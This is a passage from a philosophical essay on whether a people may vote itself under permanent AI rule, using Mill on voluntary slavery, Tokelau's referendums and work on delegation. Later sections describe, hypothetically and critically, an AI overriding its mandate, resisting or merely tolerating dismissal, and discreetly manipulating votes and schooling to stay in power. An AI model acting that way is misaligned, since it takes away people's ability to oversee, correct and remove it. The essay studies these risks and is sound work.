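New Zealand's remaining powers over Tokelau resemble delegation, though they did not begin that way. A vote for benign AI rule would instead be an irrevocable transfer of power. Mill discusses the individual version of such a transfer in *On Liberty* (1859), where he thinks the law is right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave.

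Mill also argues that adults should be free to make their own choices as long as they harm nobody else, but his reasons for respecting those choices no longer apply once someone has sold himself into slavery. One reason is that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what he has chosen desirable, or at least bearable. A slave's staying with his master is no such evidence, because he cannot leave. The other reason is that people usually promote their own good best by their own means, and the slave has given up all later use of his liberty. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

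The argument can be adapted to a people. If the AI's subjects cannot remove it, the fact that they remain under its rule is no evidence that they still want to be ruled by it. And if we respect a people's choice of a form of government because it matters that peoples decide their own affairs, that reason gives little support to a decision that prevents them from making any later ones.

One difficulty is that people are generally thought free to make irreversible choices, such as having children or donating a kidney, and countries sometimes merge permanently. But a kidney donor can still decide nearly everything else in her life, and a people that merges with another still votes in the larger state. Mill himself says that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, but not to give it up altogether. By this standard, a people could give an AI permanent control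 of its traffic lights, but not of all its common affairs.

Each voter would also give up much less than the man in Mill's example, since the AI's subjects would keep their private freedom. Someone like Kolodny, who doubts that belonging to a self-governing people is valuable in itself, can therefore accept Mill's argument about persons and refuse to extend it to peoples. But anyone who objects to AI rule on grounds of self-determination thinks that a people's power to decide matters. They can say without contradiction that the value that supports letting a people choose its government also counts against a choice that would end its power to choose.

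Voting for permanent AI rule is in one respect worse than selling oneself into slavery, because the majority also gives away the self-government of everyone who voted against it. The losers of an ordinary election can try to win the next one, but these voters would have no later election in which to reverse the result.

Mill's conclusion concerns what the law should enforce, so it doesn't imply that outsiders may stop such a vote by force. In a nearby passage, he considers a person who wants to cross an unsafe bridge. If harm is possible but not certain, he thinks others should warn the person but not hold him back. By analogy, if a people could later dismiss its AI ruler, neighbouring countries could warn against the experiment but should allow it. If the people could not dismiss the AI, Mill's argument implies that the vote would not bind them once they changed their minds.

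If a people chose to be ruled by an AI, only the AI could then hold them to that choice. But their consent could justify its rule only while they could withdraw it, and the AI would have to leave if they did. If it stayed because it governed better than they could, its rule would be justified by its competence and no longer by the original vote.

### People who never voted

Suppose that every adult in a country votes for permanent AI rule in 2060. By 2200 all of those voters would be dead. Even if they could give up their own share in self-government, it is hard to see how they could give up their great-grandchildren's.

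People born in a democracy never consented to its constitution either, but they inherit the power to amend it. A child born in Tokelau during the 2007 vote is now an adult and could take part in a third referendum. Someone born under the AI would inherit its laws without the power to change them.

The argument is compatible with people making some lasting decisions for their descendants. From 1966, New Zealand encouraged Tokelauans to resettle there, and PMN News reports that about 8,600 now live in New Zealand, compared with 1,576 on the atolls. Parents who emigrated changed the lives of grandchildren they could not consult, but left them able to make their own decisions, including the difficult one to go back.

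A repeated vote might solve the problem. Slater imagines that a society votes to let an AI called Landru make all its policy, and asks whether a vote every fifty years on keeping it would be enough. Slater doesn't say how often people must vote, but thinks their say must be regular and more than occasional, because autonomy depends on how a person or a people lives over a long period. Fifty years looks too long. Someone who turned eighteen just after one vote would be nearly sixty-eight at the next, and many people would die without having a say.

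The rule for counting the votes matters as much as the interval. If dismissing the AI took a two-thirds majority, a people could vote for self-government by the same margin as Tokelauans did in 2007 and still not get it. It would be better for the AI's authority to end automatically unless a majority renewed it. A people that could not agree would then regain self-government, provided it could still govern itself.

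### Central banks, courts and dismissal

Democracies already let unelected officials, such as central bankers and constitutional judges, make important decisions. A defender of AI rule may think an AI would simply be a more capable official of this kind. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such delegation works only because the people who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take its powers back.

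A central bank, for example, publishes the minutes of its meetings, and its governor must answer questions in the legislature. Legislators have economists to advise them and can see whether inflation is near its target. If they are dissatisfied, they can appoint a new governor or change the bank's mandate. Rost points out that these checks are largely independent. A secretive bank may still have to explain itself to a committee, and politicians can replace a governor whose explanations they don't believe. Courts are harder to control, since voters usually can't sack a judge for an unpopular ruling, but a people can amend the constitution that its judges interpret.

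Rost thinks a large enough gap in ability would make all the checks fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the agent for themselves. Publishing the AI's reasons would not help if no human could follow them, and neither would questioning it in committee. A right to dismiss it for bad performance would be hard to use if nobody could recognise bad performance. The AI might also be able to influence the measures people used to assess its record.

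Such a gap could turn delegation into an irrevocable transfer without anyone voting for one. Rost describes a legislature that gives an AI a single task, sees that it does the task well and gives it another. Each step is sensible and democratic, but over time the legislature decides less and less itself. In a crisis the AI might also act beyond its mandate, and if it succeeded, the legislature would probably approve afterwards. In Slater's story, politicians similarly follow Landru's advice for years until one departs from it, with bad results, and the outraged citizens vote to let Landru decide everything.

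Some of these worries do not apply to benign AI rule. If the AI makes no serious mistakes, people are not harmed by being unable to detect such mistakes. Rost's argument still matters because a people that can no longer use its right of dismissal may have lost self-government even though every law that protects it remains in force.

### A recall that nobody is competent to use

Suppose the constitution lets a majority dismiss the AI at any time, and the AI would comply. But it has governed for a century, and nobody is competent to use that power. Rost thinks a formal power to override an AI is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to exercise it. Whether he is right about this case depends on what people are unable to do.

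A people ruled by an AI may be unable to tell whether it governs well, but that alone need not make their power to dismiss it worthless. A patient can dismiss a surgeon without understanding surgery, and a people might dismiss an AI simply because they wanted to make their own laws again. Wanting that takes no expertise, though they would need some idea of what they would be giving up.

It would be much worse if no human being knew how to manage the ports, the hospitals or the currency afterwards. People would have the right to dismiss the AI, but using it would be as reckless as passengers dismissing their only pilot in mid-flight. The AI's subjects would lack the decent alternatives that Lovett and Zuehl require authors to have. The Tokelauans who doubted their own skills had been running their public services for years, and people would have much better reason for the same doubt after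 a century of AI rule.

A people that wanted to keep a real power to dismiss the AI would therefore have to keep practising government. It might run its own schools and harbours, train officials who could replace the AI, and occasionally have them take over a department for a year. Their decisions would sometimes be worse than the AI's, and the people would have to accept this to remain able to dismiss it. This arrangement would be delegation combined with some self-government, rather than benign AI rule.

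The power also depends on whether the AI would actually leave. Rost lists several reasons it might. Its makers might give it a lasting willingness to accept correction, or build it so that it could not resist, though nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. It might also reason for itself that it ought to accept dismissal. If its willingness were the only safeguard, its subjects would depend on its goodwill, like the tenant whose landlord always sets the boiler to suit her.

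### Approval that the AI has produced

Stilz requires people's affirmation to be free, and a vote may not show that it is. Suppose an AI holds a vote every ten years and 95 per cent of people always ask it to stay. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of anything might get the same result however it governed.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI's rule is good for people. If people judged freely, they would approve a good ruler nine times in ten and a bad one twice in ten, so their approval should raise the observer's estimate to about 82 per cent. But if the AI could win approval nine times in ten whether its rule was good or bad, approval would not be evidence of good rule, and the observer should stay at 50 per cent.

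The scenario assumes that the AI is good, so the vote isn't needed as evidence of that. The vote is needed to make AI rule the people's own choice, and it cannot do this if the AI has made the choice for them. The AI may still win votes by governing well, since people who approve of it because their hospitals are excellent are responding to a good reason. But their approval would not make AI rule their own choice if the AI had secured it by choosing what they read, adjusting the history lessons and timing the vote for when the public was in a good mood.

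A well-meaning AI that believed people would be worse off without it might think it kind to discreetly persuade them to keep it in power. Even if it resolved never to campaign, it would still write the textbooks and answer children's questions, and it could influence their views that way. Human governments run schools too, but their opponents can start newspapers, win office and change the curriculum. The AI's opponents would have nobody of comparable ability on their side, unless an independent AI argued their case.

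The first vote, before the AI had any power, would be easier to protect. Even then, people who already relied on AI advisers might be getting advice from the same AI they were voting on. Slater insists that voters must at least be informed. This requires an AI whose reasons some people can understand and explain to the rest, though even an accurate explanation can be selective.

One way to judge a vote to keep an AI ruler is to ask how people would have voted if the AI had recommended its own dismissal. Some people would rightly have taken the advice into account. But if 95 per cent would have voted to dismiss it only because its recommendation had changed, the vote to keep it was not much of a decision by the people.
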